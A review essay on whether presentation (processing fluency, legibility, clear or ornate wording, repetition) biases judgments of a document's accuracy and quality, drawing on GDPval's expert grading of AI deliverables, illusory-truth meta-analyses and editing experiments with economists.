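# Fluency, Halo Effects and the Credibility of Well-Presented Documents

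## The question, and how experts grade documents

People who judge a document respond to how it looks and reads as well as to what it contains. Psychologists study this using several concepts. Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read, see or understand, whatever its content. The halo effect is the spread of one good or bad impression to ratings of unrelated qualities. The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident speaker or writer is more likely to be right. Much of the evidence comes from lay judges, who have neither professional knowledge of the subject nor training in scoring it. Whether presentation also influences experts now matters in practice, because AI companies measure their systems by asking professionals to compare reports and slide decks written by AI with the work of people.

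Suppose a finance manager at a hospital group asks two analysts whether the group should lease or buy its new scanners. Both reports recommend leasing, use the same figures, and leave out maintenance costs after the fifth year. The first opens with a half-page summary, uses short sentences and has one legible chart. The second presents the same material in long paragraphs and three fonts, with a table split across two pages. The manager has to choose the better report and picks the first.

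### When a preference for presentation is a bias

The two reports differ in presentation (wording, layout, length and tone) but match in substance (whether the content is correct, complete and fit for its purpose). The manager's choice may be sound. Reports are meant to be used, and the first one takes less time to read and gives readers fewer chances to misread a number. If the manager says "I can take this one into the board meeting", presentation is a legitimate part of the judgment.

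The manager would be wrong to say that the first report is more accurate or that its author was more thorough, since both reports have the same figures and the same gap. That would be mistaking presentation for substance, which is the bias at issue here. People usually ask a single question about quality, and one way to catch the bias is to ask separately which report is better and which has the more reliable analysis. A manager can defensibly call the tidy report better, but the analysis is equally reliable in both, so favouring the tidy one on reliability is a mistake.

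In practice, presentation and substance are harder to separate. If the second report's broken table drops a row, its bad layout has removed content. If the hospital group asked for a two-page board paper, two unreadable pages do not serve their purpose. Clarity can also work against a document, because a reader may spot the missing maintenance costs sooner in a clean cost summary than in a dense paragraph.

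A single overall verdict doesn't show why a grader preferred a document. A grader might say "the first is better" because it is easier to use or because they wrongly believe it is more accurate. The best-known professional test of AI-written documents collects verdicts of this kind.

### How GDPval's experts grade

That test is *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and editing. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work experience. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response, such as a memo, spreadsheet or slide deck. The grading results come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

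The method is blinded pairwise grading, in which a judge ranks documents for the same task without knowing who or what wrote them.

1. A professional from the relevant occupation opens the request and its reference files.
2. The grader sees two or more deliverables without labels, some by AI models and some by human professionals.
3. The grader ranks them. In a later version of the paper Patwardhan and colleagues give the criterion: which deliverable "better fulfilled the task request given its reference files".
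4. The grader writes a detailed justification.

For the main results, the researchers collected three outputs from each model for every task and had three people grade each output, for a total of nine comparisons per model per task. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to the human's. Ties are possible, and the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a combined rate of wins and ties, according to the research group Epoch AI.

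The project required its expert graders to have at least four years of experience in the relevant occupation and screened them with an occupation-specific questionnaire. A comparison in the gold subset took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated that the work itself took 404 minutes on average, so a first grading took a little more than a quarter as long as doing the job.

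Even so, the experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between human graders. They scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then measured agreement as one minus the gap between two graders' scores. A win against a tie therefore counts as half an agreement. Two graders choosing at random between win and loss would reach 50%, and two choosing at random among win, tie and loss would reach about 56%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. When other experts reviewed the cases that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had lost to the human, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead.

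Disagreement on this scale suggests that many pairs are close, and in a close pair a small difference in presentation could decide which document a grader prefers. High agreement would not rule out bias, since two graders who both mistake polish for accuracy will agree.

The team removed model names from file names but left style and content alone, and it concedes that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The blinding was also never meant to hide presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues say that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format and aesthetics alongside correctness, and some graders cited formatting as a reason for their choices. These written reasons are useful, but they don't show when a grader has mistaken polish for rigour, because that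 grader will sincerely write "more rigorous".

### Polish as a sign of care

Sensible professionals make that mistake mostly because polish has been a decent clue to accuracy. Analysts who check the fonts have probably checked the sums as well.

The standard way of thinking about such clues is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed and *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes in its modern form. In this model, a judge uses visible cues to infer something that is not directly visible, called the criterion. Researchers measure how strongly each cue goes with the criterion in the world, which Brunswik called ecological validity, and how strongly the judge relies on each cue. The correlation between the judgments and the truth measures the judge's accuracy. In an early application from 1955, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical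 psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation with the patients' tested IQ was 0.47, so the clinicians did far better than chance, but their estimates were still often inaccurate.

Brunswik's term "ecological validity" now causes confusion. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* explains that Martin Orne later used it to mean how well laboratory findings carry over to the outside world. "Cue validity" is the safer name for Brunswik's idea, which is how strongly a visible feature, such as polish, correlates with the hidden quality that people take it as a sign of.

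Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all analysts are careful, and that 80% of careful analysts hand in a clean-looking report, compared with 40% of careless ones. A manager who sees a clean report can then put the chance that its author was careful at two in three, up from one in two. If everyone gets software that produces clean reports 95% of the time, however careful the user, that chance falls back to one in two. A manager who still treats a clean report as a sign of care will then overestimate the chance that its author was careful.

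Something like this may be happening in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before journals accept them. They used a statistical detector to identify abstracts probably written with a language model's help. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they compared the complexity of the writing, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, with whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

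The finding supports the general worry about cue validity better than any claim about polish, because the measure gives higher scores to long words and long sentences, which is close to the opposite of easy reading. Detection of AI use is imperfect, and scientists who rely on AI may differ in other ways, so Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. Publication is also not independent of the prose, since referees read it. The old positive relation may partly reflect referees rewarding an impressive style, and the new negative one may reflect referees growing suspicious of text that reads as machine-made. The data also end before more capable models appeared.

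Cue validity also explains why access to the evidence matters. A manager with five minutes and no source files has little besides polish to judge a document by. With the scanner price list open, the manager can check the totals, and polish then adds almost no information about whether they are right.

### What an effect size means for a win rate

Experiments in this field use many scales, including seven-point ratings of truth, essay marks and judgments of an author's intelligence. To compare results across these scales, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If clear reports average 5.4, unclear ones average 5.0, and the ratings have an SD of 2, the effect is 0.2 SD. Statisticians call this number d.

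Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) point out that most people find d hard to picture. They mention McGraw and Wong's 1992 proposal to convert it into the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In McGraw and Wong's example, given in the handout *CL*, young American men average 69.7 inches in height (SD 2.8) and young women 64.3 inches (SD 2.6), so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

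The same step converts an effect on ratings into an effect on pairwise grades. If two reports have equal substance but better presentation raises the first one's average rating by d, the gap between their ratings averages d. Each rating has an SD of 1 in these units, so if the two vary independently, the gap has an SD of √2. The first report wins whenever the gap is above zero. If the ratings are normally distributed, this happens with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution below x.

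| Presentation effect | Win probability, independent ratings | Win probability, ratings correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 SD | 53% | 54% |
| 0.2 SD | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 SD | 64% | 69% |
| 0.8 SD | 71% | 79% |

A shift of 0.2 SD, which psychologists usually call small, raises the chance of winning an even comparison from 50% to about 56%. That matters on a benchmark, where successive models can differ by less. In GDPval's analysis of time and cost, OpenAI's o3 beat the human professional 35.2% of the time, and its successor GPT-5 did so 39.0% of the time.

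Each of the conversion's assumptions can fail. It assumes the two scores are independent, which is doubtful when one person rates both reports, because a harsh grader is harsh on both. That shared harshness cancels out of the comparison, so the presentation effect is larger relative to the remaining variation, as the right-hand column shows. The formula also ignores ties and, for convenience, assumes that scores follow a bell curve with equal spread. Real pairs are seldom equal in substance either, but the formula can easily include a difference. If the plainer report is better in substance by 0.3 SD and the polished one gains 0.5 SD from presentation, the polished one still wins about 56% of the time.

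When everyone in an experiment rates the same text, the SD reflects only differences between judges. Ratings of real reports also vary because the reports differ in quality, so the SD is larger and the same shift in points gives a smaller d.

In a between-subjects experiment each judge sees one version of a document, and in a within-subjects experiment each judge sees several and can compare them. Our manager with two reports on the desk can compare them too, as can every GDPval grader. Comparison can weaken or strengthen the effect of appearance. Someone who sees only the untidy report may not notice how much its layout affects their impression, whereas someone with both can see that the figures match and discount the fonts. But putting two documents side by side also makes a difference in looks hard to miss, and a grader who cannot separate them on substance may rely on it. An effect from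 a between-subjects study is therefore only a rough guide to pairwise grading, even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Three questions for each effect

It matters whether the effect replicates, because a striking result from one small sample may shrink or vanish when another team repeats the study with more people. An inflated d also inflates the win probability calculated from it.

The question is whether presentation also influences the grades experts give. Students rating essays on unfamiliar subjects have little besides presentation to go on. Trained raters, such as examination markers, have learned to apply a scoring scale but need not be experts in the subject, so their results may not hold for a lawyer grading a contract memo.

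Does the effect of presentation on credibility persist when readers have time and the means to check? GDPval is the reference point here, because its graders spend an hour or more on each comparison and have the reference files. Someone judging a single page in half a minute has far less of both. Even with the files, a grader can recompute the cost of the scanners from the price list but can't settle whether the recommendation weighs the risks sensibly. On points like that, presentation probably still has some influence however long the grader takes.

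## Easy reading and judgments of truth

Few people know whether the Láscar volcano in Chile erupted in April 2006. If they have to guess, they may rely on how easy the claim is to read. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly with single sentences of trivia that participants could not check. A long report also contains many statements that readers must accept or reject, so it matters which kinds of ease make a statement seem truer and how strong the experimental evidence is for each.

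### How ease becomes evidence

Suppose the manager at the hospital group reads, for the second time that morning, that leasing scanners costs less than buying them. The sentence is easier to read this time, but the manager notices only a vague sense that the point is straightforward. Because the manager doesn't connect this feeling to the earlier reading, it seems to come from the claim itself, which makes the claim seem likely to be true. If this account is right, anything else that makes a sentence easier to read, such as darker ink, should have the same effect.

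*When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) describes two compatible explanations for why people take ease as a sign of truth, when it could just as well be a sign of something else. Norbert Schwarz proposed that people hold informal theories about what their mental effort means. He and Piotr Winkielman asked people to recall childhood events, then led them to believe either that happy memories come to mind more easily or that unhappy ones do. The same ease or difficulty of recall led people to judge their childhoods differently, depending on which theory they held. Christian Unkelbach argued that people learn such theories from feedback. People repeat true statements more often than false ones, so true statements are usually easier to process, and readers who trust ease tend to be right. When he reversed this pattern by showing people a run of statements in which the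 legible ones were false, they then rated legible statements as less true.

Scholl and colleagues asked whether people also learn how far to trust ease. In the first of their five experiments, 88 students at a German university judged whether 56 obscure statements were true. All of them were, but the colours made some easy to read and others hard. From feedback after each answer, one group learned that the easy-to-read statements were the true ones, and the other learned that ease of reading was unrelated to truth. Across the five experiments, people relied on ease more when doing so had already led them to right answers. In lens model terms, they adjusted their reliance on a cue to its validity. But they got feedback right after each judgment, and professionals who grade reports seldom get any.

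Trusting a text because it is easy to read can be reasonable, since ease goes with several good signs of truth, including coherence and agreement with what the reader already knows. A reviewer makes this point in the published *Peer Review File* for *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the research on repetition. But people are bad at telling whether ease comes from coherence or from the font.

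Ease of reading may also have to stand out to affect judgments of truth. In 2008 Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke reported that colour contrast affected truth ratings when it differed from what readers expected, as when a legible sentence follows several faint ones. On this view, clean print would not make the next report seem truer to someone who reads cleanly printed reports all day.

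The influence of ease should fade once readers see where it comes from. Scholl and colleagues describe a study in which people judged their own assertiveness by how easily examples came to mind, but stopped doing so when they could attribute the ease to something irrelevant. People can also overcorrect, as Daniel Oppenheimer found when people judged how common something was and could see an obvious alternative reason for the ease. Halberstadt and Catty (2008) found that people who thought about the reasons for a judgment relied less on familiarity. GDPval's graders have to write a justification, which may help a little, although a grader can choose first and find the reasons afterwards.

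Some psychologists doubt that ease of reading is the main reason a statement seems true. According to the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues describe alongside the fluency account, a statement seems true when the things it mentions already have coherent links in the reader's memory. Reading "leasing costs less" strengthens the link between leasing and low cost, so the statement seems truer on the next reading. Both theories predict that repetition will raise belief, but they seem to differ on the effects of ink and typeface, which can make a sentence easier to see without adding links in memory.

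### Repetition

In the usual experiment on repetition, people first read or hear a batch of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a second batch that mixes the old statements with new ones. People give the old statements more credence, which is called the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early version by Hasher and colleagues (1977), whose false items included "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". When participants came back two and four weeks later, they rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

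A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues pooled the results of 51 studies. Ye and colleagues report that its estimates of the repetition effect depended on the comparison. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations (SD) between the first and second occasion, while repeated statements were rated 0.53 SD truer than new ones at the final test.

Ye and colleagues analyzed far more data, from 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They estimate an effect of 0.37 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. This is lower than the earlier estimate, but it includes a correction for small studies. The uncorrected estimate, given in the paper's supplement, is 0.57 SD. The correction is needed because small studies with dull results often stay unpublished, so the published ones tend to show large effects. Ye and colleagues estimated how much the effect grows as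 studies get less precise, then used that to estimate what a very precise study would find. They warn that this method is less accurate when results vary as much as these do. Even so, 0.37 is the better figure to use. Under the simplest conversion from SDs to win rates, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than an equally plausible new one about 60% of the time.

The effect also varies widely between set-ups. Based on the variation that Ye and colleagues report, the true effects have an SD of about 0.45 around the mean. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one set-up in five would show no effect or a reversed one.

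The size of the effect depends largely on what people do when they first encounter a statement. It was 0.47 SD among people who only read or listened to the statement and 0.42 SD among those who did an unrelated task, such as rating their interest. Among people who had to judge whether the statement was true, it was only 0.10 SD, with an interval that includes zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth early makes people recall what they know, though this protection seems to wear off after about two days.

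Learning that a statement is false can reverse the effect of repetition. When experimenters told people after the first batch which statements were false, repetition lowered belief in those statements by 0.90 SD. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only seven results. Labelling statements "false" appears to have worked less well, as repetition still raised belief by 0.27 SD across five results.

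Giving people more time for the final judgment did not detectably change the effect, which was 0.37 SD when they took as long as they liked and 0.42 SD when they had five seconds or less. This is limited evidence about professional grading, because people who set their own pace in these studies saw only a sentence and had nothing to look up.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* models people as gathering evidence until they have enough to answer "true" or "false". Repeated statements took less time to read, and people leaned towards "true" when answering them. When the analysis included reading time, people also appeared to gather evidence for "true" faster. If the effect is mostly an initial lean, strong evidence on the other side should outweigh it, which may be why the effect shows up so well with trivia.

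### Contrast and typeface

Reber and Schwarz (1999) gave the fluency account its best early support by making statements easier to read without repeating them. They showed people statements in colours that contrasted strongly or weakly with the background, and people judged the high-contrast statements true more often. As Scholl and colleagues note, this suggested that ease of processing made statements seem true, and that repetition was only one way to produce it.

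Later work has given the idea less support. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, showed 62 students 40 statements they had not seen before, half in strong colours and half in pale ones. The average truth rating was 4.22 out of 7 for both. Contrast did affect some participants' ratings, but in opposite directions depending on how they made their judgments.

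The more direct challenge comes from *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024), which reports two online studies designed to repeat the 2008 finding about unexpected ease. Aktepe and Heck preregistered one of them, fixing and publishing their plan before collecting data. They varied how many faint or legible statements came in a row before a switch. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier. Yet neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected truth ratings. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

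This failure is informative because people did read the legible statements faster. If they hadn't, a defender of the theory could have said that the colours were too similar. Legibility sped up reading, but the theory's later steps, from a feeling of ease to a judgment of truth, did not follow. A defender can still reply that reading a fraction of a second faster is not the same as feeling that the reading is easy. In the Garcia-Marques study, people took about 7.5 seconds to answer legible statements and 8.0 seconds to answer faint ones, a difference that many would not notice.

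Repetition still affects judgments of truth in cases where contrast does not. The reviewer of the Ye paper warns against concluding from this that links in memory matter and ease does not. Researchers have not matched the two manipulations for how much ease people feel, so contrast may simply change ease by a smaller amount. The weaker manipulation is still the more relevant one for someone who wants to know how a typeface affects a report. Even the contrast manipulation in the Garcia-Marques experiment, where the pale version of orange was a faint yellow on a white screen, was more extreme than almost anything an analyst would hand in, and two ordinary business typefaces differ far less than that.

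A well-known font experiment tested a different prediction, that hard reading makes people think harder. Alter and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 students short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and those who got them in a hard-to-read font did better. If that effect were general, readers would scrutinize a badly printed report more closely than a clean one. Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people slightly but had no effect on how many puzzles they solved.

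### Concrete wording

Concrete wording can also make a sentence easier to take in. Verbs that describe an act ("the nurse lifted the patient") are more concrete than adjectives that sum it up ("the nurse was helpful"). In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people believe concrete statements more than abstract ones with much the same content.

Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, tried to reproduce the concreteness effect in two preregistered experiments with trivia statements, and Hansen himself supported the attempt. Her team set in advance the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, and neither experiment found a larger one. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, because a small study can miss a real effect. She concludes that there is considerable cause to doubt the concreteness effect, and reason to be sceptical of other truth effects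 that rest on subtle changes.

In the same thesis, Henderson had more success with repetition. She tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found an illusory truth effect that shrank as the delay grew. Dechêne and colleagues had found little sign that delay mattered, and Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern across studies. Henderson's evidence on this point is more direct because she varied the delay within one design, while the meta-analyses compared experiments that also differed in other ways.

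Other changes in wording might still affect judgments of truth, even though concrete wording did not. Concreteness is a small change to a single sentence, and whether editing a whole paper raises the marks experts give it is a separate question. Still, this evidence gives little reason to think that a report's individual claims become more credible when its author picks plainer verbs.

### Whether knowledge and care protect

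Most of these experiments use statements that participants are unlikely to know about. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition also raised students' belief in statements they knew to be false. A student who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean may still find "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" a little more plausible the second time. The researchers called this knowledge neglect, meaning that people have the fact in memory but do not use it. Psychologists had long assumed that people who knew the answer would use it and so would not be affected by repetition.

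The researchers established what students knew by using norms from earlier groups or a knowledge check at the end of the experiment. Both measures were lenient. Under the norms, a falsehood could count as known if 60% of the earlier group had answered correctly, even though the other 40% had not. The final check asked students to choose between the true and false versions, which is easier than spotting a false statement on its own. Students probably only half knew some of the "known" falsehoods when they rated them.

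Fazio and colleagues also fitted two models to the answers. In the first, people search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the second, ease comes first, and people may rely on it without searching their memory. The second model fitted better, which is the basis for the claim that people rely on ease despite what they know. Whether ease comes first is still disputed, because a memory-first model fits the same data about as well if it assumes that people find it harder to recall what refutes a falsehood than what confirms a truth. The effect also seems to have a limit, since Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make wildly implausible statements more believable.

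None of this evidence comes from tests of subject experts. The main difference between a student who once learned the name of an ocean and an auditor who has read lease agreements for ten years is probably how readily the relevant knowledge comes to mind. Ye and colleagues coded more than a dozen features of the studies they pooled, from the response scale to the length of the delay, but not the judges' professional expertise. The evidence from known facts is a reason not to assume that experts are immune, but it can't show how large the effect on them would be.

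Professionals might also differ from students in how hard they try. Garcia-Marques and colleagues varied effort at the moment of judgment. They told half their participants to give their first intuitive answer and the other half to be careful and accurate. Half of each group also had to hold a string of eight characters in memory while rating the statements, which used up attention. Only one of the four resulting groups was told to be careful and had no memory task.

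A study of 113 undergraduates used repetition to make statements easier to process. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements averaged 5.73 and new ones 4.28, a gap of 1.45. Care reduced the gap by roughly a third, to 1.03 among careful, unburdened participants, who still called 71% of repeated statements true, against 46% of new ones.

When colour contrast was the source of fluency, the careful, unburdened group reversed the usual effect and rated the faint statements as truer. The researchers suggest that these students noticed the colours, suspected a bias and overcorrected. People may see familiarity as a good reason to believe a statement but ink colour as a poor one, and so discount only the colour. This explanation is appealing, but it rests on 62 people in four conditions, about 15 in each, and the usual effect only just reached significance in the other three. The reversal also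 does not prove better judgment, since doubting a statement because it is legible is as much a mistake as believing it for that reason. The researchers did not record whether the careful students got more answers right.

In the contrast experiment, the careful, unburdened students spent only about 10.6 seconds on each statement and had no reference material. GDPval's graders had the files and an hour or more. If ten seconds of care reduces the effect of repetition by a third, checking a claim against its source ought to reduce it more, but only for claims that the source can confirm or refute.

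### A repeated claim against a clean typeface

A consultant's report usually states its main claim in the summary, argues for it in the body and restates it in the conclusion. Research on repetition gives some reason to expect that a claim such as "leasing is cheaper" will feel truer on the last page than on the first, regardless of what the pages in between contain. Rewording the claim each time would probably not prevent this. Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.63 SD for paraphrased statements and 0.36 SD for exact repeats, a difference that was not significant after they allowed for other features of the studies. They also found an effect of 0.47 SD for opinions and marketing claims, which are closer to a recommendation than trivia is, though this estimate came from only 12 results.

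These effects should be smaller for graders. Graders judge claims as they read them, and judging truth early cut the effect to about 0.10 SD in the laboratory. They also expect a conclusion to repeat the summary, so they can easily see why its claims feel familiar. It is unclear how much a third appearance adds, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the test. If a grader opens the price list and finds that leasing costs more, repetition may well count against the report, since each restatement reminds the grader of the error.

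In pairwise grading, unlike in the trivia experiments, the grader compares two documents that may make the same claim. When both reports recommend leasing, reading the first makes the claim familiar in the second, so repetition would raise the grader's belief in leasing without favoring either report much. Repetition could favor one report when the two disagree on a matter of judgment that the files leave open. For example, one report might recommend leasing three times while the other recommends buying once.

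A clean typeface should have almost no effect on whether readers believe the claims. The laboratory effect is doubtful even with text that is hard to see, both reports are probably in ordinary black type, and the grader will have stopped noticing the typeface after a page or two. Charts, layout and the rest of the page design could still affect credibility in other ways. But if the manager thinks the tidy report has more accurate figures, the legibility of its letters is probably not the reason.

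## Clear prose and the judged quality of the thinking

A grader judges a report's argument and its author's ability as well as its individual claims. Easy-to-read prose can improve those judgments even if it does little to make any single claim more believable. The best evidence for this comes from professional economists, whereas most research in the field relies on students.

### Ease and understanding

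Suppose the two scanner reports differ only in how they word the same argument for leasing. One says that scanners lose value quickly, so the hospital group should let someone else own them. The other says that "the obsolescence profile of the asset class favours externalising residual-value exposure". The manager may think better of the first analyst because the sentence was easier to read, which would be the fluency effect again. But the manager may also think so because they understood the argument. Readers can't give credit for an argument they haven't followed, and a busy reader will follow less of the second report.

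Clear prose may raise ratings of the thinking because it is easy to read or because it helps readers understand the argument. If ease raises ratings by itself, clear prose should help sound and unsound arguments alike. If understanding raises them, clear prose should raise ratings of sound arguments but lower ratings of unsound ones, because readers can see what is missing. A good test would give experts strong and weak arguments, each in clear and unclear wording. Most experiments change only the wording, so they can show that wording affects ratings but not which explanation is right.

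### Thirty economists and thirty papers

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) tested whether better prose makes economists think more highly of a paper. Feld is an economist, and Lines and Ross work for Write Limited, a New Zealand consultancy that helps organisations write clearly. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics doctoral students and offered free editing in return. Only four of the students were native English speakers, and no journal had yet accepted any of the papers.

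Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper. One worked on structure, mainly by rearranging the introduction, and the other polished sentences and words. The students then checked that the edited version kept their intended meaning. Feld, who unlike the editors had the expertise to alter the economics, took no part in the editing.

Thirty economists judged the results. All had doctorates and had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. Each judged ten papers, five original and five edited, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists did not know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six guessed at the end that the research was about writing. Feld and colleagues asked them to spend around eight minutes on each paper, but the median time was 4.5 minutes.

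A separate group of 18 writing professionals, such as copywriters and technical writers, judged only the prose. They rated the edited papers higher on writing quality (by 0.60 SD), ease of finding the key messages (0.58 SD) and freedom from mistakes (0.67 SD).

The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points better overall than the originals on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.20 SD). They put their chance of accepting a paper for a general economics conference at about 59% for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. These are stated intentions, since no real conference place depended on them. The table also splits the papers by the writing professionals' ratings of the original prose.

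| Change in economists' judgment after editing | All 30 papers | 15 worse-written originals | 15 better-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.20 SD | +0.29 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Chance of accepting for a conference | +8.4 points | +11.1 points | +5.8 points |
| Chance of rejecting without review | −5.1 points | −6.0 points | −4.2 points |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 points | +5.1 points | +3.0 points |
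| Quality of the writing | +0.20 SD | +0.40 SD | −0.01 SD |

Across all 30 papers, the gains in overall quality, conference acceptance and publication prospects are statistically significant, but none of the gains for the better-written originals is. Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for badly written papers. This is plausible, but the difference between the two groups' gains in judged quality could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The difference is much larger in the writing professionals' ratings, with a gain of 1.04 SD for the worse-written papers and 0.17 SD for the rest, but part of it is probably an artefact. The same professionals' ratings of the originals determined which papers counted as badly written, so a paper that happened to get harsh raters went into that group and then seemed to improve when other people rated the edited version.

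The 0.20 SD effect is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.39, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large. An effect of 0.20 SD would mean a win rate of about 56% for the edited version under the simplest conversion. That probably understates the effect in a direct comparison, because the ratings are about a third less spread out once Feld and colleagues' regression removes the differences between papers and between economists. On that basis, an economist choosing between the two versions of one paper would prefer the edited one roughly 59% of the time.

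### What the editors changed

An economist can read an abstract and an introduction and skim the rest of a paper in four and a half minutes. Feld and colleagues chose this set-up because it resembles how conference committees and some journal editors screen papers. The language editors in the study followed a guideline that Feld wrote to help an expert with ten minutes to spare. A GDPval grader has more than an hour for each comparison, which is enough time to work out a badly written argument. The effect of clear prose may well shrink with that much time, but Feld and colleagues did not vary reading time, so their results can't show by how much.

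The guideline also went well beyond style. Each abstract had to state the research question, how the paper answered it and the main findings. The results section had to open with the main results, and tables had to sit in the text rather than at the end. If a student had left the main finding out of the abstract and the editors added it, an economist who then rated the paper more highly would be responding to information that a hurried reader of the original might have missed, so the higher rating would be at least partly fair. The technical content of the whole paper may be unchanged, as Feld and colleagues say, but what a reader takes in during four minutes has changed a good deal.

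Editors also cut hedges that seemed unnecessary, such as "fairly" and "I would argue", which may have made the papers sound more confident. They corrected errors too, and the writing professionals saw the largest improvement in the number of mistakes. The experiment changed structure, wording, hedging and spelling at once, so it can't show which of these changes influenced the economists' judgments.

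Feld and colleagues did not ask the economists about substance alone, such as whether the statistical methods were sound, so the overall ratings can't separate a fair reward for good writing from a bias. The closest evidence is the economists' ratings of the writing itself, which rose by only 0.20 SD, about a third of the rise in the writing professionals' ratings. The economists' overall ratings rose by as much as their ratings of the writing, so they may not have been judging the two separately.

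Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells plain writing, and Feld sometimes freelances as an editor. They preregistered the experiment and published the data, which limits how much their financial interest could have shaped the result. Still, an independent replication with longer reading times would be very useful.

Simplifying a text can also damage its content, and experts sometimes notice. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* evaluated Korean consent forms that a language model had simplified. Readability scores improved, but experts gave lower ratings to the descriptions of surgical risks and to the forms overall, apparently because the simpler text had lost content that surgeons and patients need.

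### Handwriting

Handwriting allows a cleaner test, because someone can copy out an essay neatly or badly without changing a word. In a 1927 experiment, James asked teachers to score four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers scored them again with the handwriting reversed. Legible papers scored nine points higher than less legible papers of similar quality.

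Three later experiments support the finding. Greifeneder and colleagues (2010) reported that legible essays received better evaluations, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Was mom right?* They traced the effect to how easily people could process the handwriting and found that markers could control for it. In *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012) describe it as a systematic bias.

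Some teachers seem to reward presentation on purpose. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80%. The compositions varied in legibility, writing tool, and decoration such as colour and underlining. Teachers let the features they considered fair and relevant affect the grade and ignored those they considered irrelevant. That is reasonable if the grade is for the whole piece of work and not just the ideas.

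Professional examiners may also be influenced by handwriting. *Legibility and the rating of second language writing*, which concerns the IELTS English test, cites Charney's 1984 argument that raters who must assess several things in limited time have to read quickly, and so rely on features such as handwriting. The same reasoning would apply to an economist with four minutes per paper. Typed reports have no handwriting, so the marking studies matter here mainly because they show that teachers, who grade for a living, can give different marks to the same words.

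### Long words

Many students believe that complicated prose makes them look more intelligent. In a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Their belief may have some basis. Oppenheimer cites research by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have higher test scores and exam grades, so in lens-model terms, long words had some cue validity as a sign of ability.

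Oppenheimer found that readers judged applications to graduate school less favourably when words were replaced with longer synonyms. In his first experiment, 71 undergraduates each read one excerpt from an application to study English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. He combined each decision with the reader's confidence on a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance). The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the versions with every third noun, verb and adjective replaced, and −2.1 for those with all of them replaced.

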